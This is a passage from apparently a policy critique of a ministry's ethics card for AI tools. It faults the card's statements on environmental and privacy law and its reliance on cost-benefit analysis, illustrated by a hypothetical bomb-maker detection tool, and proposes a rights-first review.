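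The card is less reliable on the law. It states that there are no human rights to the environment, although the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean and healthy environment in 2022, with Britain voting in favour. That resolution isn't binding, but a team relying on the card wouldn't know it exists. On privacy, the card suggests that a national emergency "might well permit" otherwise prohibited uses of data. It does advise teams to consult a lawyer, and they should, because an emergency doesn't remove the need to show that each use is necessary.

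The deeper problem is that the card relies on cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a tool for finding bomb-makers outside any armed conflict would save 30 lives a year and lead soldiers to kill five harmless people whom they could have arrested. The tool could pass because the lives saved outnumber the deaths. Human rights law would still treat each of the five deaths as a violation, because a state can't justify killing someone unnecessarily on the grounds that it saved others elsewhere.

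The ministry could correct this and still use cost-benefit analysis. Teams would first ask whether the planned use would violate anyone's rights. A lawyer would answer that question, and test results would be broken down by group. Teams would then weigh costs and benefits only for the uses that remained. Under this approach, the bomb-maker tool could not recommend killing someone when an arrest was possible, but the police could still use it to decide whom to investigate.
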